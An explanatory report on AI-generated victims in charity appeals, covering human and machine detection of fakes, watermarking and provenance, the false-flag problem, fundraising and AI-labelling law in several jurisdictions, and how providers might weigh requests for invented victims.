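People are poor at recognising realistic AI-made pictures. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 British adults ten pictures each, half of them AI-made. All the pictures had circulated online as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Participants saw each picture for ten seconds, then judged whether AI had made it. They recognised 67% of the AI pictures that looked unrealistic but only 54% of the realistic ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

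The 54% figure may overstate the participants' ability to spot fakes. Someone who calls every picture AI-made will catch every fake, so the figure means little without knowing how often the same people called genuine pictures fake, and the researchers analysed these judgements only for the AI pictures. Unlike people scrolling through appeals, the participants also knew that some of the pictures were fake.

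People recognised 61% of the more emotional AI pictures and 58% of the less emotional ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers think the pictures may have had a weaker effect because they appeared without the story, name and plea that accompany a child's picture in a real appeal. They also sorted the pictures by how negative or positive they seemed, which isn't quite the same as how moving they are.

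After each judgement, participants saw the verdict of a commercial detector called Hive and could change their answer. They changed it for 34% of the unrealistic pictures and 41% of the realistic ones, and were more likely to switch when they had been less sure. The researchers had chosen a tool that classified all their pictures correctly, so the experiment can't show how many people would have given up a correct judgement on bad advice.

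Text gives readers even fewer clues. In Long and colleagues' experiment, readers of the unlabelled health posts did not suspect AI. Viewers can also miss clues unrelated to how a picture looks. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one video in which a soldier standing in the snow says she is soaked and freezing, then asks whether she has earned a follow.

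Careful viewers look for visible mistakes. According to Melanczuk, a flag in the Lily Jay Foundation's clips flickered over the influencer's arm as she pointed at it, and the foundation's logo contained a spelling error. Garbled lettering was a good clue in that case, but it was also the main evidence for the false claim that Saeed Ismail, a real young man in Gaza, was AI-generated. The words "pealistic" and "spfcation" appeared on his blanket, which his mother had bought at a market. Manufacturers also make spelling mistakes, and as image generators improve, a growing share of the misspelt products in appeals will be real.

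### A hidden mark

Google introduced its watermark, SynthID, in 2023. When a Google model makes a picture, SynthID slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and a detector can later check a copy for that pattern. For text, the generator slightly favours some words over others, and the detector looks for this bias. A thorough rewrite or a translation can remove the bias.

The pattern is in the pixels themselves, so it can remain even when much of the image is lost. Google's chatbot Gemini recognised all ten lightly edited screenshots of Google-made images in a test by Indicator, a publication about online deception. It failed on a picture that a student had cropped heavily and covered with random distortions.

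SynthID helped expose a fake picture after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. A bullet had grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, who gave television interviews at the scene while still bleeding. Social media users shared a picture of a make-up artist apparently painting blood on his face and called him a "crisis actor", according to AAP FactCheck's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*. Gizmodo put the picture into Gemini and found the SynthID mark. Google's reverse image search also flagged it as "made with Google AI", according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*. The chatbots Grok and ChatGPT described the picture as genuine when people asked about it.

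The check cleared a real victim by showing that the scene was invented, but only the interviews and a selfie he took soon afterwards established that he had been shot.

The absence of a watermark proves much less than its presence. Google opened a public website for checking files on 7 October 2026, but it recognises only material from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Novak (2026), *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*. Open-source generators and companies outside the scheme leave no such watermark, as TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* points out. A fraudster who knows this can use their tools instead.

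The checks have also gone wrong on files they should have handled. When The Intercept (2026) tested Gemini three times on a picture of someone crying that the White House had posted, the third answer contradicted the first. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, had the same trouble with a video, and found that Gemini consistently gave both false positives and false negatives under certain conditions. Part of the problem seems to be the chatbot that reports the result. Novak made an entirely synthetic picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace, and Gemini described it as a real photograph with Grimace added.

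Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's tool had described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Even if the tool made no mistakes, the phrase "made or edited" would cause problems for charities, because it covers both an invented child and a real child whose photograph somebody widened with AI, as staff in Bracegirdle's survey did.

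### A signed record

A provenance record works like a seal on a letter. The best-known kind, Content Credentials, follows a standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

A camera or program that supports the standard records facts about the picture, such as which device or AI model produced it and when. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the picture's data changes. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret digital key, and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key, recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry, so the record becomes a history of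 the picture.

The record's signature is very hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record. It is stored in the file with the picture, and many websites drop this extra data when they make a smaller copy of an upload. A screenshot leaves it out too. Losing the record doesn't make a picture look false, because nearly all pictures online lack one. This is a good reason to use both a record and a watermark, as OpenAI has done since May 2026. The watermark can survive a screenshot, and the record can carry details that a watermark can't.

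A signed record would help most with genuine footage that people doubt. Critics claimed that a video from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid group backed by Israel and the United States, was fake. A spokesperson sent Novak a screenshot of data that placed an iPhone in Gaza, but never sent the original file, and anyone can edit a screenshot. A signed record would have been much better evidence that a phone recorded the scene, though it could not show what was happening outside the frame.

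A signature also vouches only for the signer. A dishonest one can sign a false description, and the check will still succeed.

### An estimate from the picture alone

Most pictures have neither a mark nor a record, so many people turn to a classifier, a program that learns from many real and synthetic pictures which features go with each kind. It then gives the probability that AI made a new picture. Unlike a watermark, a classifier needs no cooperation from the company behind the generator, but its answer is always an estimate. The Quint, an Indian news site, ran the fake picture of Ostrovsky through two classifiers and got 78.3% from Hive and 97% from Sightengine.

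Classifiers also flag genuine pictures as AI-generated. In May 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of five leading detectors. Three of them often mistook real images for AI, according to IDMO's *Audit*. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 13.3% of real news photographs overall, and that the worst, ScamAI, flagged 40%, though ScamAI's website advertises 95.3% accuracy.

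The head of another detector company, ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can trigger false alarms, and that "news images from conflict zones" often have several of these qualities. Photos that a frightened person takes on a cheap phone and sends through a messaging app often have them too. A scammer using a generated face can choose a clear, evenly lit portrait. If he is right, detectors will wrongly flag real photos of people in wars and disasters more often than real studio portraits.

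Better tools also mistake real images for AI-made ones. Hive, the detector that was right about every picture in Farooq and de Vreese's experiment, rated a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at a café as more than 95% likely to be AI-made. According to iAfrica, the video was real, and Reuters had verified it by comparing the background with stock footage of the café. The *New York Times* tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in February 2026. Nearly all of them failed to detect a synthetic picture of a seaside port, and some flagged a real photograph from the war between Israel and Hamas as possibly fake, according to DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*.

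### What a perfect detector would pass

If somebody fixed these problems and built a tool that was never wrong about how a file was made, it would report the following about some of the pictures from earlier cases.

| Picture | Did AI make it? | Is the person real? | Where did the help go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil's cancer film | No | Yes | His family got $700 for the day's filming |
| "Henry Clerk" on Facebook | No | The face is Hunter Bigham's | To scammers |
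| Charity Right's generated children | Yes | No | To school meals |
| Maurice Blackburn's detention camp images | Yes | Real detainees gave the accounts | Nobody was collecting |
| Saeed Ismail and his blanket | No | Yes | To his family |

The tool would pass the staged film and the stolen photographs but flag the images from the charity that was feeding children and the law firm that was illustrating real testimony. A camera that signed its files would have given Khalil's film a valid provenance record, because it was footage of a real boy in a real hospital.

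The result in the first column is still useful. If a charity says "here is a girl we met last week" and the picture carries a watermark, the charity needs to explain why. But donors want to know what is in the other two columns, and they can't learn that by examining the file.

### Who gets flagged

When most appeals are genuine, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real victims than fake ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 appeals are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine appeals. These rates are hypothetical, but more favorable to the detector than NewsGuard's. It would flag 450 fake appeals and 475 genuine ones, so 51% of its flags would be wrong.

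The detector is accurate, and it flags more real people than fakes only because there are so many more real people. If *f* is the share of appeals that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *b* the share of genuine appeals that it flags, then the share of flagged appeals that are genuine is *b*(1 − *f*) / (*b*(1 − *f*) + *sf*). Here are the results for the same detector with different numbers of fakes.

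| Fakes among 10,000 appeals | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Share of flags on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

In the bottom row, half of all appeals are fake, as were half the pictures in Farooq and de Vreese's experiment, and a flag is nearly always right. In the middle row, the 13.3% false alarm rate from the NewsGuard audit would mean about 1,264 genuine appeals flagged as fake, and nearly three quarters of all flags would be wrong. For only a tenth of flags to be wrong with 500 fakes, the detector could flag no more than 50 of the 9,500 genuine appeals, or about one in 190.

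The example also favors the detector by assuming it can catch every kind of fake. If 250 of the 500 fakes use staged or stolen photographs, the detector will flag those no more often than it flags genuine appeals, so it will catch only about 12 of them, by accident. It then finds fewer than half of the frauds and still flags 475 real people.

Such a detector is still useful. A platform that investigated all 925 flagged appeals would find that about half were fake, compared with one in twenty if it picked appeals at random. Problems arise when a platform or a crowd treats a flag as proof that an appeal is fake. In December 2026, IBTimes UK's *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (2026) reported that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, would restrict recommendations for realistic AI content that creators had not disclosed. Creators can contest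 a wrong detection, which is a necessary safeguard, but a family with a sick child may need the audience before the case is decided.

### Real people who had to prove it

The accusation against Ismail came from a pseudonymous Bluesky user called Rev. Howard Arson, not from a classifier. Arson had more than 20,000 followers and had examined the blanket closely. He later took the accusation down but told Novak that he remained sceptical. He also gave a good explanation of how he might have been wrong. He said that people who see a feed that is half synthetic come to assume the same proportion holds everywhere. He was judging a case from the middle row of the table above as though it came from the bottom row.

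Arson also thought a photograph of Sahar AlAjrami was fake, until he found the same sandals she was wearing in a Libyan shop's Facebook listing from June 2022. The sandals have a panda's head on them and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI". In the photograph she sits in the rubble with two of her children, including her ten-year-old son Odai, whose leg is in a plaster cast. She says an Israeli drone shot him in the foot. While strangers discussed the sandals, she was hoping to get him to Egypt for treatment.

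Novak settled both cases by checking with the people themselves. Ismail walked around his room on a video call, showed the view from his window and sent his Palestinian identity card. AlAjrami showed the sandals on a call in the middle of the night, by the light of a phone, with her brother translating. GoFundMe, which collects identity documents and receipts for expenses, said it had verified both campaigns. These checks covered whether the person existed and whether money was reaching them, which a detector can't establish. They also required a reporter's time and a working internet connection in a war zone, which most people under suspicion don't have.

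The suspicion had some basis. Bluesky said it had found individuals who each ran hundreds of accounts, and Molly Shah, an activist who spends her days talking to people in Gaza, had come across scammers, though she said they were a minority. Hany Abu Hilal, an English teacher with three children, kept losing his accounts for spam. Novak confirmed he was real, but someone who asks many strangers for food will look much like a spammer to a moderator.

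### The liar's dividend

Arson doesn't seem to have wanted anything from Ismail's disgrace, but other people gain when the public stops believing evidence. Convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss true evidence as fake, and the benefit to people who do this is called the liar's dividend. Novak describes X accounts devoted to claiming that Gazans are staging their own suffering. Before image generators, the people running such accounts had to argue that a photograph showed actors. Now they can just call it AI, and viewers have no quick way to refute the claim.

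Chatbots can unintentionally make it easier to dismiss real victims as fake. In August 2025, Grok wrongly told users that a news agency photograph of a skeletal girl in Gaza had been taken in Yemen years earlier, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025). After the Bondi attack, Grok called an authentic photograph of a survivor "staged" or "fake", according to TNX Africa. Anyone who wanted to deny either event could then quote an apparently neutral source.

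These cases can't show how many people changed their minds, and some of those sharing the "crisis actor" story would have believed it without a picture, since conspiracy theorists were saying the same about shootings long before 2022. Long and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of a false accusation, because their AI label was apparently false and still made the health posts less believable. If a false accusation did as much damage as the accurate note on Zhao and colleagues' Facebook appeal, a family like Ismail's could lose a quarter of its potential donors. The accusation may well do more damage, since it alleges fraud and the note came from the charity itself.

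## Laws, fundraising codes and company rules

Saeed Ismail had to prove to strangers that he existed, whereas an American state that accuses a fundraiser of fraud has to prove in court that the fundraiser lied. Fraud law and the fundraising codes deal mainly with what donors come to believe. Newer laws on AI content deal with how a picture or text was made, so an appeal can satisfy one set of rules while breaking the other.

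### When misleading donors is fraud

The leading American case concerns VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans that hired two companies to raise money by phone in Illinois and let them keep 85% of it. Between 1987 and 1995 the companies collected about $7.1 million and passed on about $1.1 million. According to sworn statements from donors, callers said the money would pay for Thanksgiving food baskets, job training and disabled veterans' rent. When one donor asked about expenses, the caller said that 90% or more went to the veterans.

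The Illinois courts threw out the state's fraud claims because of three earlier Supreme Court rulings that had struck down laws against charity appeals with high costs. One of these laws was a village's rule that charities must spend at least 75% of their receipts on their cause. Asking for donations is protected speech, and high costs are a poor test of fraud, since a small or unpopular charity may have to spend a lot to find each donor.

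In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois's fraud case against the fundraising companies go ahead. A fundraiser does not commit fraud merely by keeping most of the money and not mentioning it. But a fundraiser may commit fraud by saying a gift will buy food baskets while knowing that 15 cents or less of each dollar is available for such things. Under Illinois law, the state must show by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knowingly made a false statement about something material, intended it to mislead the listener, and succeeded. The Court did not decide whether these companies had done so.

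This test is narrower than the definition of deception used for the cases above, which does not require intent. An American state could not win a fraud case against Hope for Life merely by showing that most of the money went on advertising. It would have a stronger case over the false diagnoses and the trip to San Diego that Daneil's mother had never planned, if it could prove that the organisers knew these claims were false.

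The ruling also weakens the defence that the money did some good. The justices held that a false promise about specific programmes remains false however worthy the other uses of the money. A charity that says a gift will send Amara back to school can't defend itself against a fraud claim by showing that it spent the money on wells. If the letter describes Amara but promises only wells, the promise is true, and the state would have to persuade a court that donors cared whether she existed. No experiment has yet tested whether they do.

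### Lies that ask for nothing

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Congress had made such lies a crime, but in 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down. In his opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy refused to treat false statements as a new category of unprotected speech, and objected that the law applied whether or not the liar stood to gain. He added that the government may restrict false claims made to "effect a fraud or secure moneys or other valuable considerations". According to Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, an encyclopedia entry, Congress passed a replacement in 2013 that covers only people who lie about their military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

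An American who invented a blogger like Amina Arraf and asked readers for nothing would therefore probably be safe from prosecution for the invention itself. The legal position of accounts that post AI-made images of crying soldiers is less clear, because some of them earn money from the attention, but the viewers who leave prayers haven't paid them anything.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to act against deception. It can pursue sellers, such as the shops with invented craftsmen, as well as for-profit fundraisers and sham charities. Its main statute doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, so a real charity that invents a child is mostly a matter for state attorneys general. Almost all states require charities and professional fundraisers to register and report their costs, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, but those reports won't reveal that a girl in a fundraising letter doesn't exist.

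### The British codes

British fundraisers face a stricter standard, because the Fundraising Regulator bans them from misleading donors even unintentionally. The 2025 code gives the example of claiming that a gift will help a particular child when the charity may spend it on something else. Fundraisers also need evidence for any claim, including an implied one, that people are likely to take literally. A charity that writes "Amara wakes at four" would therefore need evidence that she does.

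An undisclosed composite also breaks the regulator's rule on disclosing altered details in case studies, even if every part of it happened to somebody. A charity that changes a name needs only a few words to explain this.

Under the same code, a charity needs permission before it takes or publishes a photograph of a child, and for a child under 13 this must come from a parent, guardian or responsible adult. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising, the professional body for fundraisers, notes that older children can consent for themselves, though a charity may choose to wait until they are 16 or 18. The rule protects real children, but because a generated face needs no permission, it also makes an invented child less work to use.

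In December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator issued its first guidance on AI. James's *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising* cites a survey in which 76% of charities were using AI, up from 61% a year earlier. The regulator recommends that charities publish a policy on how they use AI, especially where donors could mistake generated content for real people or situations. *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising* (2026), by the law firm Withers, explains that charities are also responsible for what their suppliers' software produces. In September 2026 the regulator extended its expectations to the suppliers themselves, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*.

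A recommendation to publish an AI policy is weaker than a duty to label each picture, because a donor who receives a letter about Amara is unlikely to look up the policy. But the rule against misleading donors still applies to the letter, so a charity can't excuse an unlabelled picture of a synthetic child by pointing to the policy on its website.

The regulator's penalties are mild. It can investigate, publish its findings and tell an organisation to stop using its badge. That may hurt a charity that depends on regular donors, but it does nothing to a thief, who never had the badge. A thief can still go to prison under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers dishonestly making false representations for gain.

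Charity adverts must also comply with the UK's advertising code, which forbids misleading people and is enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority. Charity Excellence (2026), a support service for charities, includes the authority's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* (May 2025) in its compliance checklist. Under the authority's approach, advertisers consider whether the audience would be misled without a disclosure and, if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the advert's message or contradict it. A note that AI made Amara's portrait clarifies little if the letter still presents her as a real girl.

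### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative systems to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. A person or organisation that uses such a system professionally, which the Act calls a deployer, must disclose when realistic images, audio or video are artificial.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the provider's mark doesn't fulfill the deployer's duty, because people can't see the mark without a tool. A charity that generates a girl's portrait has to add a visible label by the time a viewer first sees the picture. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

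The two duties started at different times for some companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking. Deployers got no such delay, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Both duties have applied to old and new systems since 2 December, though nobody has to go back and label pictures they generated before August.

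A voluntary code of practice gives the practical details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, and those that don't must show it another way. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the code includes one icon for fully generated content and another for human-made content partly changed with AI. A commitment to make watermark detection work across companies begins on 2 February 2027. That could eventually help, because Google's checking site recognises material from only a few companies.

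### Whether an invented girl is a deepfake

The Act requires deployers to label a picture only if it is a "deep fake", defined as AI content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A portrait of Amara resembles no particular existing person. On a literal reading, a charity that invented a girl's face would not have to label the picture, while a scammer who copied a real girl's face would.

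The European Commission (2026) rejects that reading in its July guidelines. In its view, it is enough that the person could plausibly exist, since such pictures can deceive people just as well. Pictures of dragons and flying humans fall outside the definition. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also concluded from the draft that a realistic picture of a fictitious person counts even if it harms no identifiable individual. DLA Piper, by contrast, calls "existing" the key word in the definition and connects it with impersonation.

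The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a donor who believes Amara is real is equally mistaken whether or not the face is a real person's. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a charity that wanted to leave its pictures unlabelled could still argue that the Act allows it.

Under the guidelines, what the audience expects matters, not intent. The deployer must consider the people likely to see the picture, including children, old people and others who may be easier to mislead. An evidently fictional or artistic work needs only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil it. Some adverts may qualify, but the Commission wants the ordinary label on works that are both creative and informative, so an appeal that tells donors about a famine would probably need one.

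Charity staff told Bracegirdle they were widening photographs with AI. Under the guidelines, filling in the edges of a picture to fit a different format usually counts as ordinary editing, but inserting a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning does not.

### What the European law leaves out

The rules are much looser for text. A deployer must label AI-written text only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission treats private correspondence as unpublished. It also considers ordinary advertising copy outside the rule, unless the copy makes claims about subjects such as health.

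The guidelines give no example of a charity appeal, and a letter sent to a million strangers is neither private correspondence nor a news article, so it is unclear whether it counts as information on a matter of public interest. Even if a court decided that it did, the charity could avoid the label by having its staff properly review the text, which must at least include checking the facts. A charity that knows Amara is invented would struggle to claim that it had checked the facts about her. The labelling rule does not apply if a person wrote the letter.

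People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label the result, even if they post it on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. By that test, a mother who illustrates one appeal for her child's treatment is probably exempt, while a man who runs fake appeals for a living is a deployer who must label his invented victims. He won't comply, so the law affects him only through the mark that his software provider must add, and he can avoid that mark by choosing software whose makers ignore the rule.

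In any case, an investigator could not identify the person collecting the money from the mark in a fake appeal. The mark records that a machine made the content, and the Commission tells providers not to process information about the person who requested the content when they mark and detect it. This protects both thieves and dissidents who generate pictures.

Article 50 does not require providers to refuse a request for a picture of a starving child. The same 2026 amendment shows that lawmakers will impose duties of that kind when they think the harm is serious enough. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards include refusal training, filters and monitoring for abuse. These images harm the person depicted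 whoever receives them, whereas a picture of Amara may have a harmless use, such as a book cover.

Labelling doesn't make a misleading advert lawful either. The European Commission states that advertising and criminal law still apply to a labelled deepfake. A charity could comply with Article 50 by writing "image generated by AI" under Amara's portrait, and its donors could still assume that the picture was protecting a real girl's privacy.

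### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, resembles the European duty on providers. It covers publicly available generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible one. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and gave large online platforms their own duties from 2027, including letting users see the provenance data attached to a file. The Act doesn't cover text, and because the visible disclosure is optional, the second charity in Amara's story would presumably leave it off.

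A New York law signed in December 2025, and in effect from June 2026, requires people who make adverts to disclose conspicuously when they know an advert contains a "synthetic performer". This is a generated figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. George the cap maker fits the definition well. Penalties are small, at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

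The New York law covers advertising for a commercial purpose by people who deal in property or services, and a charity's request for donations doesn't clearly qualify. Lawmakers were mainly concerned about actors and models losing work. The disclosure they wanted would also suit invented victims, but it may not apply to the appeals where donors most often see them.

### What the companies forbid

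AI providers set their own rules in addition to the law and revise them often. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation. They also ban using a real person's realistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits fraud, scams and using its models to convince people that they are talking to a human. So a company that let donors chat with Amara in the first person would have to tell them that software was answering.

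The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses bans scams, deceptive impersonation and claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone made generated content. The last of these comes closer to the problem of synthetic victims than a general ban on fraud. But a charity can mislead donors about Amara by printing the portrait beside the letter, without claiming that anybody photographed her. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, has had similar bans, but it has little chance of seeing a breach because people can download the model and run it on their own computers.

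Companies that host appeals can check who is asking for money. GoFundMe requires organisers to give accurate information that is unlikely to deceive donors, and it promises refunds for up to a year if something is wrong. Both policies apply to an appeal for an invented child, whether or not anyone used AI to create it.

Meta bans scams, and in 2024 it began requiring users to label realistic video and audio that they had made or altered digitally. The requirement did not cover still images, although Meta could label them itself if it detected AI. Instagram's new limits on recommending undisclosed AI images go further, but fraudsters who pay for adverts rely less on recommendations than small charities do.

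### What the companies have caught

AI companies also publish reports on accounts they have banned. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts that had translated and written messages to keep conversations going in a romance scam on several social networks. After receiving the information, Meta linked the activity to a scam compound in Cambodia.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence, useful for writing replies to targets. Users reached Claude through the bot's operator, so they did not need Anthropic accounts. Banning such an operator can affect thousands of scammers, but the operator can also switch them all to another model.

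These reports show that scammers use commercial models, and sometimes how. They can't show how many do, because they cover only the accounts that the company caught and chose to write about. The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of their romance conversations, so there may be many more such accounts. A rise in published cases could mean more scams, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

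OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. That is encouraging, but people who ask whether a message is a scam are easier to count than scammers, whose requests for help with an affectionate message look like anyone else's. One successful scam can also do more harm than several correct warnings prevent.

### Amara's three appeals

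The table applies the rules to the charity that admits Amara is an example, the charity that doesn't, and the thief who copies the letter. Every row except the last assumes that the appeal includes a realistic AI portrait.

| Rule | Charity with the explanation | Charity without it | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fraud law | Little to prosecute | Possible, if the state proves a knowing, material lie | Fraud |
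| UK fundraising code | Complies if the explanation is clear | Breach | Outside the regulator's practical reach, but a crime |
| EU duty to label the portrait | Probably applies | Applies, on the Commission's reading | Applies if he does this regularly |
| New York's advertising law | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, as he sells nothing |
| AI companies' terms | Allowed | Arguably banned as deception | Banned |
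| Any rule on AI content, if a person wrote the letter and it has no AI picture | None | None | None |

The charity that tells donors Amara stands for many children can get into more trouble under the AI rules than the one that doesn't. If it forgets to label her portrait as AI-generated, it may have to answer to a European regulator. The other charity can drop the portrait and have a copywriter invent her without having to answer to that regulator, even though it is the one misleading its donors.

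That second letter would still break the British code, and so would an undisclosed composite, even if the charity spent every pound on wells. In the United States the outcome is less certain. St. Joseph's Indian School sent its letter from Josh Little Bear years before these AI laws existed, and they would not apply to the same letter today if a person wrote it. A state attorney general would have to prove that the school knew the letter was false in some way that mattered to donors. The school would answer, as it did to CNN, that the story was true of real children.

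## What providers of generative models should permit, detect and label

When a charity asks a model to invent Amara, the provider sees the request before any donor sees the letter. The model can help, refuse, ask a question or mark the output, but it has to choose within seconds and usually knows nothing about the charity. None of the company policies described above specifically mentions invented victims, so the judgments below, and any figures without a source, are inferences from the earlier cases.

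### Request, account and publication

When a request arrives, the model has the user's words, the conversation so far and any instructions from the operator, the business whose app the person is using. It seldom has proof that what it has been told is true. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, notes that Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and asking which response would be the best policy for all of them.

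Suppose, for example, that 10 of 1,000 people who ask for a portrait of a girl beside a well are thieves, and that each would take $1,000 from donors. Suppose also that a refusal makes one thief in twenty give up, while the rest use another tool. Refusing everyone then prevents $500 of theft on average, which is worthwhile only if a refusal costs each of the 990 honest users less than about 51 cents. Under the same assumptions, if 900 of 1,000 people who ask for a plea from a made-up boyfriend are thieves, refusing everyone prevents $45,000 of theft on average, which is worthwhile if a refusal costs each of the 100 honest users less than $450.

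The answer also depends on how easily thieves can go elsewhere. If only one in 200 gives up after a refusal, the limit for the portrait falls to about 5 cents. Refusing a request achieves less as the models that anyone can download improve.

An account's history can reveal a scam that a single request would not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran fake dating profiles, translated chats with their targets and generated images of forged passports. Translating an affectionate message is innocent on its own, and according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scammers' requests were about that simple. An account that writes as a lonely investor one day and a police officer the next is much harder to explain as innocent use.

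But OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, so the account histories alone had not been enough. Banned networks often try to start again. A scammer may also use several companies' models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company sees only part of the scheme. To look for patterns, a provider must also scan private conversations, including those of aid workers writing up what survivors told them.

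Some of the people running these scams may be victims too. Conversations in the Cambodian network mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the possibility is a good reason for providers to pass evidence to the authorities as well as close accounts.

Once an appeal is public, others can see who is collecting the money, what the page promises and whether donors complain, but they usually can't see how it was made. Full Fact found Google's hidden watermark in some of the pictures used with invented feel-good stories about British politicians. Other posts used real photographs of an American boy who had died of leukaemia. Only one of these had been edited with AI, to add Nigel Farage, so a search for watermarks would have missed the rest. The Lily Jay Foundation's clips had already reached their audience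 when reporters exposed them.

### Seven requests

| Request | What the provider can know | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of wrongly helping | Who else could stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refugee for a novel | The user says it is fiction | A writer loses a useful tool | A thief gets a character he could have written himself | The site that hosts his appeal |
| A charity's composite, with a line that says so | The line is in the letter | The charity learns to keep quiet about composites | The charity deletes the line | Trustees and regulators |
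| The same letter without the line | Only what the user admits | A true story may go untold | Donors believe in a girl who doesn't exist | Regulators, if somebody complains |
| A drawing that shields a survivor | The style, but not whether she agreed | The charity may show her face | She finds her story in an advert she never approved | Her caseworker |
| A photorealistic flood victim for a donation page | The purpose, if the user states it | A small charity has no picture that day | Donors take the picture as evidence | The donation site |
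| Messages to a stranger from a persona in sudden need | That the speaker is invented, if the user says so | Someone in real trouble has to write alone | The stranger may lose their savings | The bank, the messaging app or a relative |
| A sample scam for teaching older people | The stated purpose | A class has a worse example | A thief gets one more message | The same people as for a real scam |

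When a novelist asks for a refugee character, the model should write her without asking for a justification, since novelists need characters who suffer. A hidden watermark on a cover portrait does the writer no harm. Anthropic warns that people can use creative work as a shield, and a problem arises if the same user next asks for a donation page about the same refugee. In that case the provider knows she is invented, which it would not have known if a different user had asked for the page.

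When a charity asks for a letter about Amara, a composite child, and wants a line disclosing this, the model should help readily because the charity has voluntarily told the truth. If this request gets more scrutiny than one that simply asks for a letter about Amara, charities will learn not to mention that she is a composite. The model can also suggest moving the disclosure from the back page to Amara's first appearance, and point out that combining three families' misfortunes makes her worse off than any of the real children she is based on.

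If a fundraising letter about someone called Amara has no line saying she is invented, the model's response should depend largely on what the user has said. A user who writes that Amara isn't real and that the letter mustn't mention it has told the provider that donors will be misled, so the model should decline and offer to write an honest version. More often, the user pastes in notes and asks for a moving letter about Amara without indicating whether she exists. Refusing that request would be unfair to a charity writing about a real person.

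Providers should also support drawings of survivors, because the style shows viewers that they aren't looking at a photograph. Crude filters can make these drawings harder to produce. Freepik sells stock pictures and runs image generators, and an earlier version of its *AI generation guidelines* listed "war" and "shot" among the words that could get an image flagged. A charity trying to draw a woman who had survived a shooting might have had to describe her without mentioning the shooting. If the charity gave up and used her photograph, nobody could undo the exposure of her identity.

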